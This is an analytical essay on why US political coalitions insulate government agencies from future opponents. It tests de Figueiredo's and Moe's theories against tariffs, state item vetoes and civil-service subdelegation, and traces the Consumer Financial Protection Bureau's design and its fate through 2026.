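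A party's decision also depends on whether its rival insulates. If the farm party's office will survive anyway, the cities will have to share even when they govern, so a flexible board is less attractive to them. The thresholds then fall to about 0.30, 0.59 and 0.86, averaged over which party wins first. So in an 80/20 contest, neither party insulates if α is below 0.44, only the weak party does if it is between 0.44 and 0.86, and both do if it is higher.

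When the two parties are equally likely to win power, they face the same tradeoff and tend to make the same choice. Both insulate if α is above 0.71, and neither does if it is below 0.59. Between those values, either outcome can be an equilibrium, because each party wants to insulate only if it expects the other to. De Figueiredo acknowledges that the equilibria in his model need not be unique.

This is why he rejects the claim that more political uncertainty means more insulation. A closer race can increase or reduce insulation, depending on how much a party gives up for the protection. In an 80/20 contest, only the weaker party insulates, whether α is 0.5 or 0.8. If the contest becomes even, neither party insulates when α is 0.5, and both do when α is 0.8. Moe's intuition survives in a narrower form, since a party always becomes less willing to insulate as its own chances rise.

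The option to insulate an agency can also break a truce that would otherwise hold. At even odds with a β of 0.6, mutual restraint is worth 6 to each party. If the cities can insulate their board at an α of 0.8, however, they can expect about 6.6 from doing so and closing the Irrigation Office, because the farm party can no longer retaliate against the board. Veto points that let a party protect its own agency can therefore make it more willing to attack its rival's.

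De Figueiredo draws two further conclusions. The more convincing one is that a party's weakness can be self-reinforcing. Insulation hampers only the weak party's agencies, so they perform worse than the strong party's, and voters may conclude that the weak party governs badly. He also argues that political uncertainty can't explain most bureaucratic inefficiency, because the parties that usually win create most agencies and don't insulate them. That holds only if agency creation is spread evenly over time. Groups that have waited decades may create several agencies in quick succession, as environmental, consumer and labour groups did between 1970 and 1972.

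### What the model leaves out

The assumption that protection is permanent is the most obvious simplification, as the history of the Consumer Product Safety Commission shows. De Figueiredo reports that insulation with a limited life gives similar results, and a simple calculation supports this for the ordering of parties. If both the protection and the losses it causes lasted five terms, the thresholds in the table would rise from 0.44, 0.71 and 0.90 to about 0.57, 0.77 and 0.92. Weak parties would still accept larger losses than other parties would, but not as large as those they would accept for permanent protection.

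The model's treatment of veto points involves some tension. A party that wins can always enact its programme, yet no party can ever remove an insulated one, although in practice the same obstacles hinder both. De Figueiredo deals with this by giving each party only one chance to insulate, the first time it governs, which represents Moe's idea that opportunities to legislate are rare. This also means that a party can't wait to insulate. A dominant party that sees its majority shrinking after thirty years can't start protecting its agencies, although that is when one would expect it to try.

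In the model, the odds of winning, γ, are also the same in every election, regardless of who won the last one. Real parties face good and bad stretches, and a party with even chances over the long run may know that it is about to lose, as many Democrats feared when they created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010. For such a party, the relevant number is its chance of winning during the years when the new agency will be most exposed, and its long-run average may be a poor guide to that.

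In *Issue-Specific Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation in US Federal Agencies*, Lavertu (2013) objects to using one number for everything a party cares about. He argues that existing models have conflicting implications, and that looking at the politics of particular issues makes the theory clearer. For example, a party might be strong overall but still expect to lose on gun control because some of its members side with the opposition.

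The result depends only partly on the equal split of β. In a variant where one side's gain is the other's loss, weak parties still insulate at lower values of α, but the neat pattern around even odds no longer holds, and the turning point can be above or below 50%.

### Radio and tariffs

De Figueiredo uses radio as a case where the usual winners built an agency. The United States had no broadcast stations at the start of 1919 and 564 by 1922, and their signals interfered with each other. Broadcasters, listeners and religious groups wanted the government to assign frequencies, and hardly anyone organised against them. The Radio Act of 1927 created the Federal Radio Commission, and in 1934 Congress merged it into the new Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

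Congress gave these agencies very little protection from later politicians. Their main instruction was to serve the public interest, which could mean almost anything. Legislators considered having the full commission decide licence appeals, which would have diluted each member's influence. They instead gave each commissioner authority over licences in one of five regions, which was quicker but gave any hostile appointee more power. In 1934, broadcasters who had lost their licences complained that the courts could review too little, but Congress kept review narrow. Selin's finding that the FCC's statute has no for-cause removal clause is also consistent with this weak protection.

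Other explanations also fit this case. Radio was changing fast, and in 1943 the Supreme Court gave that as the reason for the agency's broad powers, calling the field "both new and dynamic". And if nobody opposed the agency, nobody was demanding crippling procedures as a condition of a deal, so Moe's theory of compromise would also predict a flexible agency. The case therefore can't show that the broadcasters' confidence about future elections made the difference.

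Tariffs are a useful case because the parties opposed each other on them. Republicans wanted them high and Democrats wanted them low. Of the thirty Congresses between 1871 and 1931, Republicans controlled both chambers in eighteen and Democrats in five. Republicans therefore held 78% of the 23 Congresses in which one party controlled both chambers, which is close to the 80/20 contest in the example. As the model predicts for such a lopsided contest, the parties showed no restraint. Democrats cut tariffs in 1894, Republicans raised them in 1897, Democrats cut them again in 1913, and Republicans raised them again in 1922 and 1930.

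In 1934 the Democratic majority in Congress passed the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act, which moved much of the control over tariffs from Congress to the president. Presidents answer to the whole country and tend to favour freer trade than legislators of their own party, so even a Republican president might keep tariffs lower than a Republican Congress would. The Democrats gave up some of their own power for this chance of keeping tariffs low. The Republicans, who usually won elections, had never done anything similar.

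The model fits the Democrats' choice in 1934 well, but it doesn't explain why they hadn't turned to insulation earlier. They were at least as weak in 1894 and 1913, when they also held Congress and the presidency, yet they cut tariffs without insulating the cuts against a Republican return. Perhaps they learned to do so only after seeing both cuts reversed.

### Why states adopted the item veto

A statistical test needs many governments facing the same choice. De Figueiredo (2001), in *Endogenous Budget Institutions And Political Insulation*, studied the item veto, which lets a governor strike single items from a spending bill. Forty-three states had it in his data, and Brown (2012) counts forty-four. In most cases the legislature proposed it as a constitutional amendment and voters approved it. This raises the familiar puzzle of why a legislative majority would give away power, in this case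 over the budget.

The item veto has the features that the model requires, though it isn't an agency. It takes power from the legislative majority, including the one that adopts it, and it lasts, since no state in the study had ever repealed it. If governors use it to cut spending, it should also appeal to one party more than the other. Fiscal conservatives who expect to stay in charge don't need it, because they can write lean budgets themselves and keep some money for projects in their own districts. Those who expect to lose might give up these projects to restrain the bigger spenders who replace them.

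De Figueiredo compared this explanation with the simpler possibilities that conservatives adopt the veto whenever they can, or that any legislature adopts it after a surge in spending. He estimated each state legislature's chance of adopting the veto from just after the Civil War to 1994, dropping a state once it had done so. He counted a party as weak if it had seldom held both chambers in the previous three legislatures.

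He first had to work out which party was conservative. In his spending data, states with more Republican legislators spent more before 1913, so he treated the Democrats as the conservative party through 1912 and the Republicans afterwards.

Historically weak conservatives with a large enough majority to propose the veto had about a 6% chance of adopting it in a given legislature, compared with 3% for those with an average record and 2% for those who had usually been in control. Conservative control alone didn't predict adoption once this history was taken into account, and neither did a rise in spending. The published version, *Budget institutions and political insulation* (2003), likewise concludes that conservatives who feared losing power were most likely to propose the veto.

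The pattern is what the model predicts, but the evidence for it is thin. The key result has a p-value of 0.05 in one specification and 0.07 in another, so chance alone would produce an effect at least this large in the predicted direction 5% or 7% of the time. These are one-tailed tests, which ignore possible effects in the other direction. The usual two-tailed tests would double both p-values. After he left out Nebraska, Minnesota and the states that adopted the veto soon after joining the Union, he also had fewer than thirty adoptions left, and his main model has eleven explanatory variables.

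Many states adopted the veto as part of a whole new constitution, where it might have been one item in a larger bargain, but the result held when he looked only at vetoes adopted by separate amendment. It also held when he measured a party's prospects by its results in later elections instead of earlier ones.

A harder problem is that the item veto may not restrain spending at all. Holtz-Eakin, in *The Line Item Veto and Public Sector Budgets* (1988), found that it doesn't change state budgets in the long run, and that its short-run effect depends on the political setting. If so, conservatives adopted a protection that didn't work, though they may have believed it would, which is all the theory strictly requires. Other scholars think the veto mainly shifts money towards whatever the governor prefers. In that case, weak parties of either kind should adopt it when they expect to hold the governorship,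 but de Figueiredo found that historically weak liberals were no more likely to do so than strong ones. His result therefore supports the prediction about weak parties only for conservatives, and only if they expected the veto to cut spending.

State administrative procedure laws should make a better test, since they are much closer to what Moe and McNollgast had in mind. De Figueiredo and Vanden Bergh (2004), in *The Political Economy of State-Level Administrative Procedure Acts*, tested five hypotheses about when states adopt them. But *Politics, Institutions and Administrative Procedure*, a review of this research, concludes that the evidence on when states adopt or amend these laws is inconclusive and that far more exhaustive data are needed.

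More data would help only if researchers agreed on what to measure. *Strategic Delegation?*, an experiment with state legislators, notes that political scientists disagree about how to define both electoral uncertainty and insulation. It counts a legislature as insulating a programme when it hands the programme to an independent agency or splits it among several agencies. That has little in common with an item veto. The definition of uncertainty matters even more. A researcher who measures how close elections are would expect a party with an 80% chance of winning to behave like one with a 20% chance, but in de Figueiredo's model those two differ most.

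## When has the United States created insulated agencies?

In de Figueiredo's account, parties insulate their agencies because their rivals may win the next election. According to Foster and Warren (2024), in *From classical to progressive liberalism*, the reformers who first pressed for expert commissions in the United States were instead afraid of their own allies.

### Why reformers preferred commissions to statutes

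American liberals of the late nineteenth century were mostly educated urban professionals. They thought big corporations were corrupting politics, and they could have joined the farmers' and workers' movements in regulating business. But those movements mostly wanted clear rules written into law, or public ownership, along with more farmers and workers in government. The liberals feared that meeting these demands would strengthen the movements and lead to more radical laws. By the 1870s, more American men had the right to vote than ever before, and Foster and Warren argue that the liberals' fears were about race as well as class.

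Liberals found an expert commission less frightening because its staff would be professionals like themselves and could keep pressing Congress for moderate policies. In the 1880s, supporters of a railway commission argued that its "honest, intelligent" members would make "radical legislation" less likely. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887.

Foster and Warren model this as two rounds of lawmaking, in which the policy chosen in the first round affects how much power each group has in the second. In a simplified example with invented numbers, regulation runs from 0 (very strict) to 10 (none). The farmers want 0, the liberals want 5, and the current policy is 7. Together they could pass a statute at 5, but the victory would make the farmers strong enough to move policy to 0 in the next round. The liberals would then be a total of 5 points from their goal over the two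 rounds, compared with 4 if they did nothing, so they don't join the farmers.

Now suppose a commission's experts could hold policy at 2 in the second round. The liberals' total loss falls to 3, so they join. The farmers gain too, because they much prefer 5 and then 2 to staying at 7. If the current policy were 6, however, the liberals would lose only 2 by doing nothing, so they would refuse even with a commission.

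Foster and Warren use that last case to explain the timing. Business grew more powerful in the 1890s, which made an alliance with farmers and workers more attractive to liberals. Southern states were also taking the vote away from many citizens, which made liberals less afraid of these allies. These changes came too late to explain the commission of 1887, but they may explain why liberals broadly supported agency regulation by the 1910s.

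In Moe's theory, fear produces clumsy agencies, but here it produces an agency that makes both partners better off, since neither could have regulated business without it. The liberals' fear is closer to the one McCubbins and colleagues describe, in which members of a coalition guard against each other. Foster and Warren also discuss a rival account by the political scientist Stephen Skowronek, who attributes support for the federal bureaucracy to a party realignment in the 1890s that put officials under less electoral pressure. If he is right, that support took hold when politicians felt safer, which is hard to reconcile with the view that fear of losing elections drives reform.

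### A hostile president or a future opponent?

Research on later agencies often conflates two explanations for why legislators insulate an agency. They may distrust the current president, or they may expect their opponents to win later. A party that holds both Congress and the White House but expects to lose the next election has no hostile president to guard against, so if it insulates an agency, it is probably worried about future opponents. A party that is sure of keeping Congress but faces a president from the other side has more reason to worry about that president.

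Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *Delegating Powers*, studied 257 major laws from the decades after the Second World War. For each law, they measured the share of provisions that gave the executive branch authority to make policy and the limits placed on that authority. They found that Congress delegates less and constrains more under divided government, when different parties control Congress and the presidency. David Mayhew had shown that Congress passes about as many important laws under divided government as under unified government. Epstein and O'Halloran replied that the laws passed under divided government leave agencies less room to act.

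They compare Congress to a firm deciding whether to make a part or buy it. Members can write the policy themselves, which takes time and expertise and tempts them to trade favours. Or they can leave the decision to officials who may want a different policy, which is riskier when the president comes from the other party.

The history of these years makes it more likely that Congress was reacting to the president in office. Democrats controlled the House in 21 of the 23 Congresses between 1947 and 1992, and every period of unified government was Democratic except for two years under Eisenhower. Democrats in unified government knew that a Republican would eventually become president, but on average Congress imposed tighter limits when the president already belonged to the other party.

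This evidence has some gaps. Epstein and O'Halloran measured how much freedom a law gave the executive, not how insulated the agency was. A law can protect an agency's board or let the president fire its head, whether it gives the agency wide discretion or very little. Their delegation measure also counts provisions without weighing their importance. A statute meant to restrain Nixon also restrained every president after him, so readers can't tell from the text alone whom Congress had in mind.

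The closing of military bases in 1988 shows the motive more clearly. A Democratic Congress wanted to save money but didn't trust President Reagan's Defense Department to choose the bases, because Democrats remembered that earlier closures had fallen mainly on their districts. Congress therefore created a temporary twelve-member commission to choose them. The defence secretary picked the members in consultation with Congress, but no more than half of the commission's staff could be people who had worked for the department.

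The secretary had to accept or reject the commission's whole list. If he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless both chambers passed a resolution against them within 45 working days, and the president could veto that resolution. Congress couldn't amend the list either. Its members had also protected the decision from their own interference, because they knew that each of them would otherwise fight to save a base at home. The commission recommended closing 86 bases, and the House overwhelmingly rejected an attempt to stop it.

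The Democrats had good reason to distrust the department. Two years later, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney proposed his own list of closures, in which Democratic districts would have suffered more than 99% of the job losses.

Two studies of agencies, rather than laws, also focus mainly on insulation from presidents. Lewis's *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003) covers agencies created between 1946 and 1997. Howell and Lewis compared 425 agencies created between 1946 and 1995 and found that those created by executive action were significantly less insulated from the president than those created by Congress. But Congress may want some protection even from a president of its own party, so this difference doesn't prove that legislators were reacting to a hostile one.

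For laws passed by Congress, distrust of the sitting president has better statistical support as a motive for insulation than fear of future opponents, which relies more on individual cases. Democrats held Congress and the White House when they gave up control of tariffs in 1934 and accepted the Administrative Procedure Act in 1946, so they had no hostile president to guard against. Moe's main examples are less helpful for telling the two motives apart. The Clean Air Act Amendments, OSHA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission all date from the Nixon years, when a Democratic Congress faced a Republican president and also had reason to worry about the future.

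Some evidence also comes from the states. Foster and Warren cite a 2013 study by Ting and colleagues, who found that states with more party competition were more likely to adopt civil service reforms. That fits the idea that governing coalitions try to protect government from future opponents, although protecting career staff is only one part of insulating an agency.

### Which agencies count as insulated?

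The answer also depends on what researchers count as insulation. Selin criticized the yes-or-no test of independence, which includes for-cause protection, and places Lewis's book among the studies that generally rely on it. *Trump v. Slaughter* ended the Federal Trade Commission's independence in 2026 by that test, but by Selin's own measure it removed one protection among many.

Her scores for leadership and for review of decisions correlate only loosely, at about 0.4. An average agency scores 0 on both.

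| Agency | Limits on who runs it | Limits on review of its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve Board | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| NASA | 1.8 | −0.1 |
| Federal Aviation Administration | −0.8 | 2.1 |
| Office of National Drug Control Policy | 0.3 | −0.7 |

Neither NASA nor the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is an independent commission, so a researcher who classified agencies only on that basis would group them together. The FAA's head has a five-year term but no for-cause protection. The agency's decisions are much better insulated from political control than its head is, because the White House doesn't review its budget requests or its messages to Congress, and administrative law judges help it make policy. NASA must choose certain officials from civilian life and has special rules for hiring scientists, but the White House reviews its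 work and the defence secretary can review its actions.

NASA's score also reveals a problem with Selin's measure. NASA scores almost the same as the Federal Reserve on leadership, although the president can dismiss NASA's administrator at will but not the Fed's governors. The score counts both rules that help an agency recruit specialists and rules that stop a president from firing people. A study that used it to test Moe's theory might therefore treat rules written to recruit engineers as evidence that a coalition feared its opponents.

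Selin's data come from the statutes in force in 2013, while Lewis and most other researchers used the laws that created the agencies. The difference matters because Congress keeps amending those laws. It changed the Energy Department's statute more than forty times after 1977. The Federal Trade Commission has also gained protections since 1933, such as administrative law judges. Founding laws are still the better evidence for what an enacting coalition wanted, because a statute in force today reflects the wishes of many coalitions. Researchers who use founding laws still have to decide when a reorganised office counts as a new agency, which the *Administrative Agency Insulation Data Set Code Book* (2011) acknowledges is not simple.

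*Political Transaction Costs and the Politics of Administrative Design* (Wood and Bohte, 2004) also uses founding laws, but for a much longer period, covering 141 agencies that Congress created between 1879 and 1988. Its theory concerns political transaction costs, roughly the time and effort that politicians must spend to change what an agency does. An enacting coalition can design an agency to raise these costs for later politicians. The long period is useful for studying fear of future opponents because it includes many changes of party control. But the sample averages little more than one agency a year, and Congress's reasons for choosing a particular design may have changed a good deal over a century.

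To check whether her measure captures real independence, Selin used a survey in which federal executives rated outsiders' influence over their agency's policy from 0 (none) to 4 (a great deal). She compared the average answers across 86 agencies. Her model predicts that White House influence would fall from 3.7 to 2.5 if an agency went from the drug policy office's structure to the Federal Reserve's. Limits on review account for almost all of this drop. Limits on leadership had no detectable effect, perhaps because a president who has put allies in charge rarely needs to interfere openly. The test is rough because the statutes are from 2013 and the survey is from 2007 and 2008.

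The survey suggests one reason studies keep finding a conflict between Congress and presidents. Executives at independent commissions reported less White House influence than other executives did, but not significantly less influence from Congress. Executives at agencies with limits on review reported less influence from both. A researcher who counts only commissions is therefore measuring insulation that seems to work mainly against presidents, and will probably miss designs meant to protect an agency from a future Congress.

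### The last three months of an administration

Presidents' appointees sometimes insulate decisions too. They often delegate powers to career civil servants, whom later appointees can't easily dismiss. In 2016, for example, the career supervisor of Alaska's Tongass National Forest used a delegated power to protect old trees from logging. Feinstein and Nou, in *Strategic Subdelegation*, collected 1,596 such delegations that agencies published between 1979 and 2019.

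Appointees serve the sitting president, so they have little reason to protect their decisions from that president. If they give away more power just before the other party takes over, they are probably thinking about their successors. The transfers are therefore a better test of fear of future opponents than most laws are.

Feinstein and Nou estimated the political views of agency heads and civil servants from their campaign donations. Appointees gave more power to civil servants whose views were closer to their own. Agencies with a fairly large political gap between the two groups (the 75th percentile) made about 1.5 fewer transfers of power a year than agencies with a fairly small gap (the 25th), in a sample where the average agency made about one.

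Feinstein and Nou then looked at the last three months before a president from the other party took office. In all 24 versions of this test, the estimated effect was an increase in transfers, but it was statistically significant at the 5% level in only ten, and in none of the eight that used ordinary linear regression. They call this evidence mixed. The sample has thousands of monthly observations, but the White House changed parties only five times in those forty years, so one unusual transition could greatly affect the results.

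In the last months of a re-elected president's first term, appointees transferred fewer decisions than usual, as one would expect if they knew their side was staying. This makes the result more convincing, because workloads alone might have led appointees to pass on more decisions at the end of any four-year term.

Their successors seldom took the powers back. Agencies published about one reversal for every 33 new transfers, and reversals were not clearly related to the political distance between appointees and civil servants. New appointees may not know which powers their predecessors gave away, and groups that like the current decision-maker may resist a change. Still, a transfer is much weaker protection than a statute, because it can be reversed without a vote in Congress. In 2020 the health secretary, Alex Azar, took back the power to sign new rules from staff at the Food and Drug Administration,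 and the next administration undid his decision.

The published transfers are only part of the total. The Environmental Protection Agency has kept many of its transfers on an internal server, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation stopped publishing its transfers in the Federal Register about two decades ago. The estimates of civil servants' views may also be inaccurate, because few civil servants make political donations. Appointees in the first Trump administration made more transfers a year than Obama's appointees made in any year, although the Trump administration was openly hostile to the civil service. Feinstein and Nou accept that appointees also have ordinary reasons to pass decisions down, such as saving time and using their staff's expertise.

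## Does the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau fit the theory?

In July 2010 Democrats passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a law on banks and markets that responded to the 2008 financial crisis. They held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, but they expected to lose many seats that November. The act created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which makes and enforces rules on mortgages, credit cards, payday loans and most other financial products that households buy. Since Democrats had an ally in the White House, any insulation they chose was probably aimed at future opponents.

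### What each theory predicts

If Moe is right, consumer advocates should have demanded protection for the bureau from the next Republican government, and Democratic legislators should have provided it even if that meant losing control themselves. Banks should have asked for procedures that would slow the bureau down and ways for politicians to steer it. President Obama should have been reluctant to insulate the bureau, since Moe thinks presidents want agencies they can direct.

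McCubbins, Noll and Weingast would expect legislators to worry about an agency that strays, and Democrats had a recent example. In 1994 Congress told the Federal Reserve to prohibit unfair and deceptive mortgage practices. Cuaresma (2019), in *Commissioning the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, recounts that the Fed issued no such rules until July 2008, by which time millions of Americans had lost their homes or were at risk of losing them. Levitin (2013), in *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, blames the bank regulators' main task of keeping banks solvent. Misleading customers can be very profitable, and a bank has to be profitable to be safe. By McCubbins, Noll and Weingast's reasoning, lawmakers who feared this kind of drift would have moved consumer protection to an agency with no other job, and kept control of its yearly budget in case it strayed too.

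Both theories can therefore explain a separate agency, but they disagree about whether Democrats should have kept control of its money.

### What Congress enacted

Dodd-Frank put the bureau inside the Federal Reserve but gave the Fed's board no say over its rules. The bureau is run by a single director, whom the president appoints for five years with the Senate's consent. As enacted, the law gave the director the same for-cause protection that members of the Federal Trade Commission then had. The director decides how much money the bureau reasonably needs, and the Fed has to pay it, up to a cap. Congress set the cap at 12% of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses and linked it to labour costs. The bureau's own lawyers can take companies to court without going through the Justice Department, and state attorneys general can also bring cases under the act.

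Giving up the yearly budget fits Moe's theory better than it fits the worry about bureaucratic drift. Levitin's account of what each side wanted also fits Moe's theory. Consumer advocates asked for more independence because they feared capture by industry and interference from Congress and the White House, particularly deregulation under Republican presidents. The financial industry asked for more political control, presumably because it hoped to influence the politicians. Levitin sat on the bureau's advisory board and supports it, but its critics describe the design in much the same way. Zywicki (2018), in *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, complains that few American agencies have combined so much power with so little accountability.

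Congress may simply have followed its usual practice in funding the bureau, since none of the main bank regulators depended on yearly appropriations. Some of them relied largely on fees from banks, which could switch to a more lenient regulator and take their fees with them. Money from the Fed also protected the bureau from that pressure, regardless of who won the next election.

Obama's administration itself proposed an independent agency with a "stable funding stream", which is not what Moe's theory predicts a president would do. Moe and Howell's claim that presidents care about how history remembers them might explain this, since a bureau that survived his successors would preserve Obama's reform. But they use the same motive to explain why presidents want control, so it would have been hard to predict Obama's choice from it.

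Another difficulty for De Figueiredo's model is that it assumes protection makes an agency work less well. The bureau's protections seem to have done little harm to its performance, because one person could make decisions quickly and the money came without a fight in Congress. By Cuaresma's count, it had returned more than $12 billion to consumers by early 2019. In De Figueiredo's model, even a party that usually wins would choose protection that does so little harm. Democrats who felt safe might therefore have chosen the same funding, so the choice alone doesn't prove that they were afraid of losing power. The bureau is also a poor example of Moe's claim that political fear produces clumsy agencies.

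### From a commission to a single director

Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, proposed a Financial Product Safety Commission in 2007. The Obama administration's 2009 plan had a director and a board, with at least one seat for the head of a bank regulator. The December 2009 House bill gave the agency a single director for three and a half years and a bipartisan commission after that. Only the Senate bill, from Chris Dodd's banking committee, put the agency under a single director permanently.

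The House version looks most like the work of politicians who fear losing power. A director chosen by Obama could have set up the bureau and written its main rules quickly. A commission would then have taken over in early 2014. If its members had staggered terms, a later Republican president would have had to wait to appoint a majority, and Democrats would still have held the minority seats.

Cuaresma found no clear reason for the Senate's choice and suggested that it may have been chance. The conference committee that reconciled the two bills started from the Senate's text, and nobody on it proposed a different structure for the bureau's leadership. Levitin (2011) defended the structure in testimony to Congress, arguing that a single head makes an agency more accountable and decisive.

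These advantages go to whoever holds the post, so Moe's theory predicts the single director worse than any other part of the design. A new director gets control of the rules, the lawyers and the money all at once, and the removal clause protects that director if the presidency later changes hands. A coalition that expected to lose power should have preferred a board on which its own appointees would keep some votes.

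Perhaps Democrats cared more about what the bureau did in its first few years than about who would run it later. That would make sense if its rules were hard to undo, since a later director would have to go through the full rulemaking procedure to repeal one. But another law lets simple majorities in Congress and the president overturn a recent regulation, and in 2017 they used it to cancel the bureau's rule on arbitration clauses.

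### What the opponents got

Moe expects opponents to trade their consent for a weaker agency, but most Republicans refused. Richard Shelby, the senior Republican on the Senate committee, wouldn't keep negotiating unless Dodd dropped the independent agency. The party's leaders told members to offer no amendments, and the committee approved the 1,300-page bill in 21 minutes.

Bob Corker of Tennessee, one Republican who did negotiate, proposed putting the bureau inside the Fed. Barney Frank, who led the House Democrats on the bill, disliked the idea at first because he wanted a free-standing agency. But the move gave the bureau higher pay for its staff and kept it out of regular cost-benefit review by the White House. Moe lists a safe location among the devices that winners use to protect an agency. Here the location was a concession to the Republicans, though someone reading only the statute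 would probably attribute it to the Democrats.

The council veto looks more like something opponents would ask for. Banks had argued that regulators must weigh consumer protection against the safety of banks. Dodd-Frank lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council, whose members are mostly other financial regulators, set aside a bureau rule that would endanger the banking system or financial stability. A veto requires two-thirds of the council, or seven of its ten votes, and the bureau's director has one of those votes. The Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)* discusses a proposal to lower the threshold to a simple majority. Opponents would have had less reason to want this change if they thought the existing veto was useful.

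Other concessions limited whom the bureau could regulate. Banks with up to $10 billion in assets kept their existing examiners, and most car dealers were fully exempt from its authority. Levitin attributes such limits to the concerns of small banks, which are present in every congressional district, and of businesses that had faced little regulation. Congress also dropped the administration's plan to make lenders offer standard, easily compared products. Moe focuses on opponents who cripple an agency's procedures, but the bureau's opponents mostly got exemptions, which left it able to act quickly against everyone else.

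### An empty post and a protected successor

Opponents then used the Senate's power over appointments. In May 2011, 44 Republican senators said they would confirm no director from either party until Congress put a board in charge of the bureau, took control of its budget through appropriations and gave bank regulators a stronger check on it. It takes 41 senators to block a vote, and in December they blocked Obama's nominee, Richard Cordray. Without a director, the bureau couldn't use its new powers over payday lenders and other companies that aren't banks.

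House Republicans introduced a bill to replace the director with a five-person commission. Levitin opposed it in testimony that Americans for Financial Reform published. The Democrats' earlier plans had included a board, but by then it would have given Republicans a share in running the bureau under Obama.

Obama installed Cordray in January 2012 without a Senate vote, and the Senate did not confirm him until July 2013. The removal clause probably lengthened the delay. A director would be very hard to remove once in office, so opponents had more reason to keep anyone from taking the job.

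Cordray resigned in November 2017, ten months into Donald Trump's presidency and about eight months before his own term ended. Trump put his budget director, Mick Mulvaney, in charge. Mulvaney asked the Fed for no money for one quarter and said the bureau could operate on its reserves. The Senate confirmed Kathy Kraninger as director in December 2018, and in a speech the next year she put consumer education first among the bureau's tools and enforcement last. Cuaresma, who once worked at the bureau, points out that neither Trump nor Congress had legal power to change Kraninger's policies. She concludes that insulating a single director had made the bureau more partisan.

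In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that Congress could not protect a lone director with this much power from dismissal. It left the rest of the bureau in place. A law firm that the bureau was investigating had brought the case, but the first president to benefit was a Democrat, Joe Biden. Director Kraninger's term ran until December 2023, but she resigned in January 2021 when Biden asked her to leave.

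If the clause had survived and every director had served a full term, Biden would have had to wait almost three years to appoint a director. His appointee could then have stayed until late 2028, through most of Trump's second term. Each party's appointee would have run the bureau for years under the other party's president, which the bureau's founders would not have wanted.

### The fight over money

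In 2024, the Supreme Court upheld the Bureau's funding by seven votes to two. A trade group for payday lenders had argued that Congress had given away its power over public money. The Court held that a law is an appropriation if it specifies the source and purpose of the money, even if Congress doesn't renew it each year.

In 2025 Republicans could cut the bureau's funding more easily than they could abolish the bureau. They held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, but they didn't have the 60 Senate votes usually needed to repeal a law like Dodd-Frank, which had passed the Senate 60 to 39. They instead used reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. Senate Republicans first proposed a funding cap of zero, but the parliamentarian advised that this broke reconciliation's rules. They then settled on cutting the cap from 12% to 6.5%, and the bill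 passed the Senate 51 to 50.

Trump had fired Biden's director, Rohit Chopra, that February, with about twenty months of his term left. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, became acting director. The statute funds the bureau from the Fed's "combined earnings", which the Justice Department interpreted in November 2025 as profits after interest costs. The Fed was making a loss by that measure, so Vought declined to request more money.

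Three federal district judges have rejected this reading, according to Mondaq's *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation Of CFPB Funding Statute* (2026). They held that "earnings" means what the Fed takes in before it pays its expenses. The most recent ruling came in September 2026, in a case brought by 22 states and the District of Columbia. The judge held that the director must request what the bureau reasonably needs, and that Vought's refusal to do so violated the separation of powers. Hers was the first of these rulings to rest on the Constitution, according to Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director's Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026).

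Mulvaney had already used the same design weakness. The Fed pays only what the director requests, so the funding protects the bureau from legislators who would refuse it money but not from a director who doesn't want any. After *Seila Law*, the president could fire a director who asked for too much. Taking the budget away from Congress had therefore given the White House much of the control over the bureau's funding.

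### The bureau in late 2026

In February 2025 Vought announced plans to cut about 90% of the staff. The employees' union sued, and in March a district judge blocked the mass layoffs. She thought the union would probably succeed in showing that the administration couldn't eliminate an agency that Congress had ordered to exist and perform particular duties. A panel of appeals judges lifted her order, but the full court agreed to rehear the case (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Hears En Banc Argument In National Treasury Employees Union*, 2026). In June 2026 the full court refused to allow a revised plan and sent the case back to the district judge, leaving her order in force.

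The order stops mass layoffs, but employees can still leave. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Sends CFPB Restructuring Dispute Back To District Court* (2026) reports that the staff had fallen from about 1,723 to 1,174 when the bureau submitted its revised plan, which would keep only 556. The administration also ended the lease on the bureau's headquarters six years early, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Court declines to consider request to cut CFPB workforce* (2026). In May 2026 the bureau said it would reassign everyone to Washington. Cai's *Federal court blocks Trump from enacting new plans to slash consumer watchdog* (2026) describes the move as likely to drive resignations.

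The lower cap isn't forcing these cuts, at least for now. The CFPB's finance chief told the court that the bureau could afford its current staff indefinitely if spending grew no faster than labour costs, according to National Law Review's *Court Pauses Litigation Over CFPB Workforce Reduction Plan* (2026). In July both sides agreed to pause the layoff dispute until the Senate acts on a new director.

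Mark Paoletta, the bureau's chief legal officer, replaced Vought as acting director in August. The Senate Banking Committee approved Trump's nominee, Brian Johnson, by 13 votes to 11 in September, as Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026) reports. The full Senate apparently hadn't voted on him by the start of December. If it doesn't vote before the new Congress meets in January, Trump will generally have to nominate him again, under the practice that The Block's *Senate panel advances Trump's SEC nominees Johnson and Levine to full Senate* (2026) describes. Johnson told senators that he doesn't intend to eliminate the bureau.

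The bureau still makes rules, but now for different purposes. *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law* (Perera, 2026) reports that in November the bureau asked a judge to uphold its rollback of fair-lending regulations.

### Which protections held?

The removal clause achieved the least. It stood for ten years but protected a Democratic appointee from a Republican president for only ten months. The exemption from appropriations kept the bureau's funding formula intact for fifteen years, and Congress still doesn't set the bureau's annual budget. The statute has done best, since it survived unified Republican government in 2017 and 2018 and again in 2025 and 2026.

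The bureau's statutory duties also gave courts a reason to stop the layoffs. A staff union, a community lending group and a coalition of states brought the main cases. These cases fit Moe's view that career staff resist political interference and McNollgast's view that courts can protect a bargain after an election. But it is much easier for a judge to order the bureau to keep its employees than to make a director investigate a bank.

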